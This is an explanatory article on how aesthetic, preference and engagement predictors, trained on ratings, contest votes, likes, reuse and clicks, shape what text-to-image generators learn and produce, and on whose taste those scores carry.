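# Whose taste image generators learn from likes, votes and ratings

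## How a learned score of taste steers an image generator

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is a well-known example, and FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4 are among the generators in use in 2026. Developers often rely on a second model, a taste predictor, which scores any image by how much people will probably like it. The predictor learned to do this from human raters' reactions to pictures: votes in photography contests, ratings from 1 to 10, choices between two images, or likes and reuse on social platforms. It can then score billions of images that no rater has seen. Developers use the scores to decide which pictures a generator learns from and which of its own pictures count as good.

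### From noise to picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take an image with its caption, add a random amount of noise to the image, and have a neural network predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. To generate a picture, the trained network starts from pure noise, estimates what to remove, removes a little, and repeats. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used 50 of these steps with Stable Diffusion in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. The network receives the prompt at every step, which is why the finished picture fits the words. FLUX.2 and some other recent generators use a closely related method called flow matching, which also turns noise into a picture in steps.

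The starting noise is random, so one prompt can yield many different pictures. This training doesn't teach the network to prefer good pictures to bad ones. The network learns to reproduce the mix of images in its training data, including dull ones, and Clark and colleagues point out that developers often don't want an exact copy of that mix. A taste predictor gives the generator a preference for some pictures over others.

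### Turning judgments into a score

Many taste predictors have scored a picture from its CLIP embedding, a compact description of the picture. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models from Natural Language Supervision*, the networks learned to predict which caption goes with which image, using 400 million pairs collected on the internet. Each network turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. Pictures with similar content therefore have similar embeddings. Captions often mention medium and style, so the embedding also carries some of that information.

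The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which dates from 2022 and which researchers still use, is about as simple as a taste predictor gets. LAION is a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, and its founder set out the steps: Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a model that predicts people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The team gathered rated images, computed a CLIP embedding for each, and fitted a linear model:

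$$\text{score} = w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_d e_d + b$$

The $e$'s are the numbers in the embedding. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the values that bring the scores closest to the ratings. Scoring a new image then requires no further ratings, and the image scores high if its embedding resembles those of well-rated images.

The first version needed only about 5,000 rated images (an older page from LAION gives 4,000). The second combined contest ratings of photographs with ratings of AI-made images and of logos. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) counts 428,632 images in that combined set. LAION then used this second version to score 2.37 billion web images, roughly 5,500 for every rated one. The team had also tried networks with more layers, and some of them predicted the ratings slightly better. But Schuhmann reports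 that the team chose the linear model because its ranking of web images looked best to them, which is also a judgment of taste, though one not recorded in any dataset of ratings.

### Three kinds of taste predictor

The LAION model is an aesthetic predictor trained on ratings of single images. Its only input is the image, so a fine picture of a dog gets the same score whether the prompt was for a dog or a cathedral.

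A preference model takes the prompt as input too, and it learned from choices between images made for the same prompt. PickScore is the best-known open example. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which a user typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie; the app then replaced the rejected image and asked again. Their training set held 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. PickScore multiplies the CLIP embedding of the prompt with that of the image, number by number, and adds up the results. To fit it, the team treated the gap between two scores as a statement about odds:

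$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If two images have equal preference scores, people are equally likely to choose either, and if one scores a point higher, people choose it about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores can be interpreted this way, so a score of 5 on its own is not comparable to a rating of "5 out of 10".

Kirstain and colleagues tested both kinds of score on 500 held-out pairs of images. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, slightly better than the 68.0% achieved by human annotators who did not know what the user had in mind. A LAION-style aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, reached 56.8%, the same as random guessing. Such a score may be a good guide to which pictures on the web people admire and still be useless for predicting which of two images users will pick for their own prompt.

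A preference model can take the prompt as input and still be a poor judge of whether the picture matches it. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave such models one image and two captions, only one of them correct. On a test of where objects stand in relation to each other, PickScore was right 50.6% of the time, close to chance. The newer HPSv3 did much better on that test, but on several others it scored well below the general vision-language model (a model that takes both pictures and text) it was built from. Su and colleagues argue that the two images in a training pair usually differ in style and polish as well as in accuracy, so a model can predict many choices from looks alone. If they are right, a good deal of what a preference model predicts is ordinary aesthetic appeal.

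Popularity predictors learned from engagement, the recorded behaviour of people who liked, clicked, shared or reused images on a platform without being asked to judge them. A typical training example pairs a posted image with a count, such as its number of likes, and the input may also include the caption or other facts about the post.

CLIP is no longer the only foundation for such scores. The company Arena runs a public site where visitors compare images from two unnamed generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used about 5 million of those votes to train a preference model built on a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used an existing vision-language model, without fitting it to votes, to grade each image's composition, colour and artistic expression, which makes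 it hard to say who the raters are.

### Where the score enters

A taste score can affect a generator at four points. Consider two imagined images, a colour photograph of a city street at dusk and an abstract painting of a few grey fields with a ragged red edge. In this example, the photograph scores 5.40 and the painting 4.94. These are the median scores Taylor and colleagues found when they ran the LAION predictor on photographs in the Metropolitan Museum and abstract paintings on the WikiArt website.

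The score can first steer a generator through the choice of training images. Schuhmann writes that the makers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on the LAION images that scored 5 or higher, about 600 million, or a quarter of the 2.37 billion. That threshold includes the photograph but excludes the painting. A threshold of 4.5 would have included both, and a threshold of 6 would have excluded both, so whether the painting is used depends on the developer's choice of threshold as well as on the score.

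Filters of this sort are still common. NVIDIA's data-curation software includes the LAION predictor as its *image.classifiers.aesthetic* module, and *BlendFusion* (2026) offers the predictor as an optional last check on synthetic training images. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) filters with an aesthetic model while trying to preserve a range of styles. *Intern Lumina U2* keeps the top 70% by aesthetic score of the images that pass its other checks. *WeLM-Image* (2026), by Tencent's WeChat Vision team, uses the score less strictly. The team trained its own aesthetic model on pairwise judgments by people or by other models, labels each of some 600 million images with its score, and uses the labels to put together training mixtures of different quality. Under that scheme the painting might stay in the pool but appear less often.

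From here on, the score applies to the generator's own attempts at a street photograph and an abstract painting, rather than to the original photograph and painting.

The second way a taste score can steer a generator is as a reward in training. The base model, which is the generator before this training, makes several images for a prompt. The taste predictor scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues did this to Stable Diffusion in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using the LAION predictor and the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The generator went from making naturalistic pictures to making artistic drawings, although no prompt had asked for drawings.

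Ban and colleagues saw a drift in the opposite direction. They trained FLUX.2 [dev] on their preference model together with rewards for following the prompt, and in some of the failures they examined, the generator had replaced an illustration style named in the prompt with cinematic photorealism. Depending on the predictor, then, a generator could drift from photographs toward drawings or from paintings toward photographs. Clark and colleagues found that the predictors they tried behaved differently for photographs and paintings, and trained a separate version of the generator for each. Developers can limit the drift by penalizing the generator for straying from the base model or by adding other rewards. *WeLM-Image* uses four rewards, one of which is for aesthetics.

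Some methods fall between choosing training images and training for reward. In *CRAFT* (2026), the generator produces images for thousands of prompts. Two preference models and an aesthetic score filter these images, and the generator is trained further on those that pass. This procedure selects training images, but its effect is closer to training for reward, since the generator learns from its own highest-scoring images. Black and colleagues treat repeated filtering of this kind as a simple form of reward training.

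Developers can also use a score after training to select or adjust individual images without changing the generator. In best-of-n selection, they generate n images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and added phrases such as "award-winning, professional" to the prompt, then kept the image PickScore rated highest. People preferred that image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Developers can also guide the generation of an image by adjusting each denoising step toward a higher score or by searching for starting noise that leads to one.

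The web filter compared the abstract painting with every photograph of a sunset. In best-of-n selection, the painting competes only with other attempts at the same prompt, so it isn't harmed by the low scores abstract art gets in general. But it can still lose its character. If the predictor favours detail, the busiest of sixteen grey-and-red canvases wins each time, and so does the most dramatic of sixteen streets.

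Learned scores are used last to test the finished generator. Researchers report the average LAION score of its images or, in one measure that Taylor and colleagues cite, the share that score above 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings on WikiArt reached 6, and only 15 of 6,685 Metropolitan Museum photographs reached 6.5. If generated pictures score similarly, an abstract painting would never count in a generator's favour and a street photograph seldom would. Kirstain and colleagues recommend PickScore for such tests because they found that its ranking of nine generators correlated at 0.917 with a ranking by people. These tests affect pictures indirectly, because developers keep the version of a generator that scores better and drop the other.

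The same crowd can also supply both the votes that train the reward and the votes that test the retrained model. Ban and colleagues had human voters judge their retrained FLUX.2 [dev] in blind comparisons, and it gained 69 points over the base model, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60 comparisons in 100. This is better evidence than a predictor's score because people made the choices. But they voted on Arena's site, which had also supplied the votes behind the reward, so the gain is weaker evidence of what people who never use the site would prefer.

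### The argument in five premises

With a score at work in so many places, it matters whose taste the score contains. The worry, put as an argument, is that image generators have taken on the taste of a small group of people and pass it on to the generators that come after them. It needs five premises:

1. The raters are a narrow group. The people whose votes, ratings, choices and engagement went into the taste predictors differ in relevant ways from the much larger public that uses generators and looks at their images.
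2. The score carries their taste. A high score reflects what those raters in particular like, beyond any quality that nearly everyone would recognise.
3. The score shifts what generators make. Filtering, reward training, selection and testing produce images that differ noticeably from what the same generators would have made without the score.
4. The shift narrows style and depicted people. The images vary less in style, composition and subject, and some groups of people appear in them more often, or less often, than they otherwise would.
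5. The results return as training data. People post and reuse the generated images, and later generators and taste predictors learn from them.

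## What a like, a contest vote, a rating and a paired choice each measure

The first two premises rest on the assumption that the data behind a taste predictor record somebody's taste. How well they do so depends on how developers collected them. Someone who rates a picture is answering a question about it, but people usually like a post without being asked anything, and many who would have liked it never saw it.

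| Signal | Question to the person | Who can give it | What else moves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | None | Anyone with an account who comes across the post | Exposure, follower count, time of posting, likes already showing |
| Contest vote | How good is this entry in this contest? | Members of the contest site, often photographers themselves | The theme and the rival entries |
| Rating | How much do you like this image? (or similar) | Anyone the developers recruit or invite | Wording, habits in using the scale, appeal of the subject |
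| Paired choice | Which of these two images is better for this prompt? | The person who wrote the prompt, or an annotator | The prompt, the instruction, the other image |

A missing like is hard to interpret because the person may have disliked the picture, scrolled past it or never seen it. Ratings don't have this problem, since a rater who dislikes a picture gives it a low number.

Developers often use contest votes as ratings, but the votes can also depend on the contest's theme and the other entries. The contest photographs in the LAION predictor's training set come from DPChallenge, a site where members enter photographs in themed challenges and score one another's entries from 1 to 10. The challenges are for photographs, so an abstract painting could not enter. A photograph of a city street at dusk would probably do better in a challenge about city lights than in one about symmetry,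 and worse against strong rivals.

What a paired choice measures depends largely on the instruction. Suppose the prompt is "a bicycle made of glass", and the generator returns a beautiful picture of a steel bicycle and a clumsy picture of a glass one. People asked to pick the better-looking image will mostly pick the steel bicycle, and people asked to pick the image that fits the prompt will pick the glass one. If the instruction is to pick "the better image", each person decides how much looks and accuracy count. A paired choice is also only relative, so it doesn't show whether the winner was the better of two fine pictures or the less bad of two failures.

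### The same picture on two accounts

The number of likes a picture gets depends on who posts it as well as on the picture itself. Suppose an unknown account with 40 followers posts the dusk photograph and gets 12 likes, while a celebrity with 40 million followers posts the same file and gets 300,000. Dividing likes by followers doesn't solve the problem. The unknown account then scores 30% and the celebrity 0.75%, probably because the 40 followers are friends and relatives.

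A popularity predictor given only the image has to give both posts the same score. Like counts vary so widely that it makes sense to predict their logarithm. The best single guess for these two posts is then about 1,900 likes, which is badly wrong for both accounts. Such errors would mostly cancel out over millions of posts if accounts with large followings posted the same kinds of pictures as everyone else. But celebrities' pictures tend to have professional lighting and styled hair, and a predictor can learn to score those features highly because they are signs of a large audience.

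The two accounts make no difference to a rating or a paired choice, as long as the raters see only the image.

### How much of popularity is in the picture

In *What Makes an Image Popular?*, Khosla, Das Sarma and Hamid (2014) tried to separate the picture's effect on popularity from the account's. They collected about 2.3 million images from Flickr and predicted each one's view count, on a logarithmic scale and corrected for time online. One predictor used only the image, including its colours, textures and objects. Another used only "social cues", such as the uploader's number of contacts and average views, the number of tags, and the length of the title. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual views, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

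| Images compared | Image only | Social cues only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 400,000 users, roughly two images each | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| About 100 prolific users, all images together | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| The same prolific users, each one separately | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

In the first comparison, the uploader's average views alone gave a correlation of 0.75. So a stranger's account is a better guide to how many views their picture will get than the picture itself. Within a single account, the picture matters more than the social cues. This suggests that developers who want to learn from likes should compare posts from the same account. *Intrinsic Image Popularity Assessment* (2019) similarly distinguishes between predicting likes from everything known about a post, including the caption and upload time, and predicting them from the image alone.

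These figures may understate how much the pictures matter. Khosla and colleagues note that a user who posts refined photographs may gain followers because of them, but their analysis counts those followers as a social cue. Image analysis has also improved greatly since 2014, so a current network could probably predict more from the picture than theirs did.

The pictures' contribution to views didn't necessarily come from their beauty. Miniskirts, bikinis, perfume and revolvers were among the objects that raised views most, while spatulas, plungers and laptops lowered them. Views are also a cruder signal than likes, since people often open a picture before they can judge it properly.

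### Popular pictures and beautiful ones

Schifanella, Redi and Aiello (2015), in *An Image is Worth More than a Thousand Favorites*, measured beauty separately from popularity. They took 10,800 Flickr photographs of people, nature, animals and cities, ranging from ones with no favourites (Flickr's version of a like) to the most favourited on the site. At least five online workers answered the question "How beautiful is this picture?" for each photograph, using a five-point scale. The researchers asked them to judge the photograph and not its subject, so a fine photograph of a spider should score well.

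The correlation between a photograph's number of favourites and its average beauty score was 0.43. Photographs with no favourites had scores across the whole scale from 1 to 5, and many very popular ones had average or low scores.

I would not read much into the exact figure of 0.43.

An average of five ratings per picture is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. The sampling probably raised the correlation, because pictures with five favourites or fewer made up 98% of the collection but only about 40% of the sample.

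Schifanella and colleagues then trained an aesthetic predictor on these ratings and used it to search about 9 million Flickr photographs for beautiful ones with five favourites or fewer. In a new round of ratings, the photographs it found had the same median beauty as the most favourited ones, and an average only 1.5% lower. The method worked less well for photographs of people, which came out 7% lower. A developer who kept only well-liked pictures would have discarded every photograph the predictor found. A high count is somewhat better evidence of beauty than a low count is of its absence, since the most favourited photographs had the highest average beauty of the three popularity groups in the original sample.

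### How earlier votes change later ones

Likes differ from judged quality partly because of differences in exposure and partly because people react to the reactions of others. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested the second cause with music. Its 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they wanted. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

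The eight worlds produced different hits, so downloads depended on more than the songs and the listeners' tastes. In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among participants who couldn't see the counts. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity, as many platforms do with posts. Songs that did best among the independent listeners rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

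*Leading the Herd astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in which researchers inverted the songs' true popularity, so unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

Votes on a working website show a similar effect. *Social Influence Bias*, by Muchnik et al., describes a five-month experiment that randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site that, according to MIT News, resembles Reddit. Artificially positive ratings made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final ratings by 25% on average. When the researchers made a rating negative, users tended to correct it. Likes may therefore overstate the appeal of posts that happened to get positive votes early, without similarly understating the appeal of posts that got negative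 ones.

None of these experiments used pictures. People can judge a picture in a second but need minutes for a song, so they may rely less on the counts when they look at images. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and media attention, than in their experiment. They measured a song's "quality" by its popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. By that standard, likes would be a much better record of taste if platforms hid the totals and showed every post to a random set of users.

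### What direct questions pick up

Ratings and contest votes avoid most of these problems, but they can still be a poor guide to what ordinary viewers find beautiful. Schifanella and colleagues trained one predictor on workers' ratings and another, with the same design, on contest votes. They tested both on Flickr photographs with few favourites. The first predictor's scores correlated with workers' ratings of those photographs at 0.34 to 0.54, depending on the photograph's subject, and the second's at only 0.11 to 0.27.

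An MIT predictor of view counts reached 0.27 to 0.37 and beat the contest-trained predictor on all four subjects. This suggests that a deliberate judgment is not always better data than a click, but the comparison is not clean because the MIT predictor also used more advanced image features.

The two predictors with the same design are easier to compare, and the gap between them has at least two plausible causes. Photographers may have different taste from other people. Contest entries are also much better on average than the pictures on a photo-sharing site, so a predictor trained on them has few examples of the difference between a blurred holiday snap and a decent one. Either way, a high score from such a predictor is weaker evidence of general appeal than readers might assume from the word "aesthetic".

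The exact wording of a rating question may matter less. In *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) compared LAION's 1-to-10 question with alternatives that included a question about aesthetic value, a ranking task and a choice between two images. LAION's question performed as well as the alternatives, and ranking performed worse. Offerman also found no significant difference between how much participants liked an image overall and how much they liked its content. If that holds more widely, a rater who loves cathedrals will give high scores to mediocre photographs of them, and the predictor will learn to score them highly too. But the samples were small and all the images showed buildings, so the experiments could easily have missed real differences.

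### Whether the predictors are "engagement-trained"

An "engagement-trained" model is, strictly, one that learned from engagement such as likes, clicks or reuse, but in a wider sense the label covers any model that learned from judgments gathered in an online community.

The LAION predictor's makers used contest votes and ratings, not likes, so it is engagement-trained only in the wide sense, because much of the data came from online communities. Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, describes how people grade images or choose between pairs on public websites and chat forums, and argues that most participants are already interested in synthetic images. PickScore also fits the wide sense, if the users of its web app count as a community. Caldas Vianna also mentions a team at Tsinghua University that hired a professional company to rate images. A predictor trained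 on those ratings isn't engagement-trained in either sense.

The two senses of engagement support different criticisms. Follower counts and the tendency of likes to attract more likes distort engagement in the strict sense, but they have little effect on a rating that someone gives without seeing other people's. A narrow group of raters is a problem in both cases. Showing that a few hobbyists supplied LAION's ratings therefore supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that Stable Diffusion learned to make whatever gets the most likes. That criticism applies to systems trained directly on likes or reuse, and to some anime generators.

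Some signals are harder to classify. Photo-contest votes are not engagement in the strict sense, because the site asks its members for a score. But if a contest's organisers chose the winner by counting likes under each entry, those "votes" would be engagement, and entrants with large followings would have an advantage.

Clicks in Midjourney, a commercial image generator, are harder to classify. In its usual layout, a prompt produces four small images, and the user clicks on one to enlarge it. The user isn't answering a question, so a predictor trained on these clicks would be engagement-trained in the strict sense. Yet the click has more in common with a paired choice than with a like, because the user is comparing images made for the same prompt, and nobody else has seen them yet, so earlier likes can't influence the choice. The click can still mislead, since someone may enlarge an image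 only to check whether the hands look right.

### How votes become "masterpiece" labels

Some anime generators learn from votes without any taste predictor. Their developers train them on Danbooru, a community-run collection of more than 8 million anime-style images. Users can vote Danbooru posts up or down, according to the fan-culture wiki Fanlore. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) turned the scores into words in the training captions. Roughly the top 8% of images got the label "masterpiece" and the bottom 8% "worst quality", with four grades in between. The generator learns what images with each label look like, so a user can add "masterpiece" to a prompt to get images more like the high-scoring ones.

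Park and colleagues found that scores varied over time and between content ratings, which separate safe images from sexual ones, so they assigned the labels by percentile within a moving window. Laxhar Lab used a similar procedure for *NoobAI XL 0.77*, a generator built on Illustrious. It adjusted what it calls "image popularity" for source, content rating and date, then labelled the top 5% "masterpiece". *Animagine XL 3.1* also reserves that label for the top 5% and takes content ratings into account. These adjustments remove some of the effects of timing and subject, but the adjusted scores still measure popularity.

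The documentation for Illustrious and NoobAI XL refers to scores and popularity but doesn't specifically mention favourites. Both models are still engagement-trained in the strict sense, because people give upvotes, like favourites, in passing to posts they happen to see. An artist's own following probably matters less on Danbooru than it would on a social network. According to Fanlore, most Danbooru images come from Pixiv and Twitter, and the community frowns on artists who post their own work. Still, an artist's fame on those sites may be the reason somebody copied the image to Danbooru.

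The practice continues in newer models. The documentation for Chenkin Lab's *ChenkinNoob XL V0.5* recommends starting a prompt with "masterpiece, best quality" and includes "year 2026" among the suggested tags. NovelAI's *Add Quality Tags Toggle* describes a setting that automatically adds "very aesthetic, masterpiece" to prompts for one of its V5 models.

Depending on the model, the word "masterpiece" in a prompt may call up the kind of image a community voted for or the kind a taste predictor scored highly, and a user can't tell which from the word alone. Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 4.0* (2025) has separate tags for quality and score, so a user can ask for a "masterpiece" and a "high score" in the same prompt. In the documentation, the developers thank the creator of an aesthetic predictor but don't explain how they assigned either set of tags.

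## Generators rewarded for predicted likes, clicks and reuse

The anime models let users ask for popularity with a word in the prompt. Developers can also train a generator to aim for popularity whatever the prompt, by using a popularity predictor's score as a reward. Picsart and Adobe published early attempts, which relied almost entirely on predictors to judge the results. Much of the later work is in advertising, where developers can count real clicks on the images.

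### Reuse on Picsart

Picsart, an online platform for editing and sharing pictures, counts how often its members reuse each image on the site in pictures of their own. In *Social Reward*, Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024) used those counts to train a model to predict the popularity of generated images. Their data cover 1.7 million images, 104,000 prompts and 1.5 million users.

Each training example consists of a prompt and two images made for it, one popular and one unpopular. An image counted as popular if it was in the top 1% for reuse over ten months, or if any of 174 influential users had reused it. An unpopular image was one that nobody had reused. The team tried to remove three other causes of popularity:

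- Both images come from the same prompt, so the predictor can't do well just by learning which subjects are popular.
- An image without reuses counted as unpopular only if enough people had seen it. The team looked at how many views other images had before their first reuse and set the threshold at the 99th percentile.
- All the images appeared under the same Picsart profile, so no creator's followers gave an image an advantage.

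The last control handles follower counts about as well as possible. The control for exposure is weaker because it only sets a minimum, so a popular image may still have had far more views than the unpopular one it is compared with, partly because early reuses made it more visible. The rule about influential users also gives 174 people much more influence than anyone else.

The predictor is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. If $a$ is the embedding of the prompt, $p$ that of the popular image and $n$ that of the unpopular one, training minimises

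$$L = \max\left(0,\ \lVert a-p\rVert^2 - \lVert a-n\rVert^2 + \alpha\right)$$

The loss reaches zero once the popular image is closer to the prompt than the unpopular one by at least the margin $\alpha$. On held-out pairs, the predictor picked the popular image 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.6% for PickScore. That lead is unsurprising, since only the new predictor had trained on Picsart data.

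The LAION predictor was right on 55.3% of the Picsart pairs but on 72.6% of the pairs from HPD v2, whose annotators judged image quality and fit to the prompt. Reuse therefore seems to depend on something besides looks, most likely usefulness. Picsart's popular prompts include backgrounds, flowers and interiors, and one of its training prompts asks for a golden round frame on black. Such a frame may be less beautiful than a photograph of a street at dusk, but it is easier for other people to use in a collage.

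The team then used the predictor to retrain Stable Diffusion 2.1. They scored a million images that Picsart users had generated and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring image for each prompt. They added an invented tag to the captions of the low-scoring images, much as the anime developers use "worst quality". When generating images, they put this tag in the negative prompt, which lists things the generator should avoid.

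On prompts from outside Picsart, the retrained generator beat the original on predicted reuse 75.6% of the time. It also won 71.2% of comparisons on the LAION score and 67.8% on PickScore, but only 43.8% on CLIP's measure of how well the image fits the prompt. Isajanyan and colleagues suggest that people may accept a worse fit to get an image that is better for editing.

The gain on the LAION score may not come from Picsart's users. Half of the 330,000 training images came from a LAION subset of 625,000, which the team added to keep the generator from drifting too far. LAION's published collection of images with predicted scores of 6.5 or higher also contains 625,000 images. If the subset is that collection, the generator also learned directly from images that the LAION predictor had scored highly.

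All these comparisons rely on predictors. In a separate small study, popular Picsart creators judged which images were more likely to become popular on the site, and agreed with the new predictor more often than with PickScore. But that study tested the predictor on images from the original generator, so it doesn't show that people would reuse the retrained generator's images more often.

### Likes on company tweets

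In *Behavior Optimized Image Generation* (2023), Khurana, Singla and colleagues at Adobe tried to train a generator on likes. They collected 168 million tweets from 10,135 company accounts, and 28.5 million of those tweets had images or other media. They drew two groups of images from a sample of these, a high group from each account's most-liked 10% of tweets and a low group from its least-liked 60%. Ranking tweets within each account removes much of the advantage of a famous brand. Tweets in the high group averaged 5,253 likes and those in the low group about 3.

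The reward came from a language model that couldn't see pictures. Other software therefore described each image as a list of colours, tones and objects with their positions. The team fine-tuned Llama, an open language model from Meta, to produce such a list from a caption, a company, a date and a desired level of likes. To score a new image, the software describes it, and the language model estimates how probable each piece of the description is for a much-liked picture. The reward is the sum of these probabilities:

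$$R = \sum_i P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\ \text{caption},\ \text{high likes})$$

Here each $t$ is a word, or a fragment of a word, in the description. The team trained Stable Diffusion to increase $R$, using the reinforcement learning method that Black and colleagues had applied to the LAION score. The average reward rose from 242.5 to 254.9 for captions from the high group and from 238.5 to 247.6 for captions from the low group.

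This increase is hard to interpret. Since $R$ is a sum, a longer description can earn a higher reward. Each extra object in a picture adds a name and four coordinates to the description, so busier pictures could explain some of the gain. The team judged the results mainly with the same reward and did not measure likes on the new images.

Two other findings may matter more than the trained generator. First, the LAION predictor hardly distinguished the two groups of tweets, with the high group averaging 4.99 and the low group 4.88. This difference is about a quarter of the gap between the median scores of the Metropolitan Museum's photographs and WikiArt's abstract paintings. In a second dataset, of stock images, the most and least engaging groups scored 5.34 and 5.32.

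Likes may still have something to do with beauty. In Schifanella and colleagues' study, Flickr favourites tended to rise with people's ratings of beauty, and the LAION predictor may miss things that those people saw. Company pictures are also mostly professional work, which leaves less variation in quality to detect. People like the whole tweet, so an announcement of free concert tickets could collect thousands of likes with an ordinary picture.

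The second finding was that a simpler method failed. The team continued the ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on images from the high group, the way one would teach it a new style. The reward fell from 242.5 to 239.0 for captions from the high group and from 238.5 to 223.6 for captions from the low group. This may be because the method uses no less-liked images, so the generator copies everything in the popular ones, including the many features that had no effect on their popularity.

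### The failure that reversed

Two years later, mostly the same team got the opposite result in *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2025). They filtered the tweets more carefully and trained a new predictor, EngageNet, which takes the image itself as input, along with the company, the date and a description. Ordinary training on images with many likes raised the engagement EngageNet predicted by 9% to 11%, while reinforcement learning raised it by only 2% to 4%.

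The choice of scoring model probably explains much of the reversal. The 2025 paper also reports scores under the old kind of reward, and by that measure ordinary training still makes the generator worse. The 2023 failure is therefore poor evidence that a generator can't learn to make popular pictures by copying popular ones. The 2025 success has a similar weakness, because the version of EngageNet that scored the pictures had trained on all the tweets, including those in the test set.

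EngageNet predicts likes much better than the usual taste scores. The table compares how various scores did on Picsart's pairs and on likes for company tweets, which the Adobe team measured relative to each account's other tweets. ImageReward and the Human Preference Score are preference models like PickScore.

| Score | Popular image picked on Picsart | Correlation with likes on company tweets |
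| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP fit to the prompt | 51.9% | 0.04 |
| LAION predictor | 55.3% | 0.07 |
| Human Preference Score (version 2 for Picsart, an earlier one for tweets) | 59.4% | 0.07 |
| ImageReward | 60.5% | 0.03 |
| PickScore | 62.6% | 0.07 |
| Predictor trained on the platform's own engagement | 69.7% | 0.62 |

When EngageNet is not given the company and date of a post, its correlation drops from 0.62 to 0.45, which is still far above the other scores. Some of what it learned from the tweets also carries over to other sites. After brief further training on 15,000 Flickr images, its predictions correlated at 0.53 with favourites per view, compared with 0.23 for a similar model that had not trained on the tweets.

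When Khurana and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on much-liked images, the average LAION score of its output fell from about 5.2 to 4.8, while predicted engagement rose. On Picsart, predicted reuse and the LAION score had risen together. A generator trained on likes may therefore differ in style from one trained on ratings, depending on which platform the likes come from. The team also noticed that their generator had learned persuasion techniques common in marketing, such as appeals to social identity.

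### Advertisements trained on clicks

Advertisers usually measure an ad by its click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared. This is a clearer target than likes. It corrects for how often the ad was shown, but not for who saw it.

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) traces reinforcement learning on predicted clicks and similar scores back to ad-text research from 2019. Later image systems included CG4CTR, which, according to *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Recommender Systems* (2024), fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on predicted click-through rates and wrote different prompts for different groups of users. In *GEM*, Gao, Jian and colleagues used an engagement predictor to help generate social media posts that combine text and images.

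A team from the Chinese retailer JD.com and two universities tested such a system on real shoppers (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*). One model writes a description of a background, and Stable Diffusion paints that background around a photograph of the product. A reward model compares two such ads for the same product and predicts which will get more clicks.

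The reward model was trained on 1.15 million pairs but predicted only 58.6% of held-out pairs correctly. Even so, in a week-long online test with more than 10 million ad appearances, the trained system's click-through rate was 7.4% higher than the untrained version's. A predictor only slightly better than chance can still be a useful reward if its errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons.

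Training on clicks alone also made backgrounds less suited to the products. The share of images that advertising professionals judged suitable fell from 84% to 60% over five rounds of training. For example, a lively sports scene may sell running shoes, but the system could learn to put one behind a face cream. When the team also trained on the match between product and background, the share stayed at 80% and click-through rates improved more than with clicks alone. Professionals had removed mismatched images before the online test, so it doesn't show how shoppers would have reacted to them.

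Chen and colleagues changed only the model that writes the descriptions, because they found that retraining the image generator had much less effect on the content. In their system, clicks influence what the images show, but the generator itself stays the same.

Better evidence that training on clicks works comes from text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the language model behind a Facebook tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's wording. They used past ads that were identical except for their text. A reward model learned to prefer the wording with more clicks, as PickScore learns from paired choices. The team also penalised length, because the language model tended to write overly long ads.

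Meta then randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either this model or an earlier one trained only to imitate good examples. Over ten weeks in 2024, the click-trained model raised advertisers' click-through rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests they liked its output.

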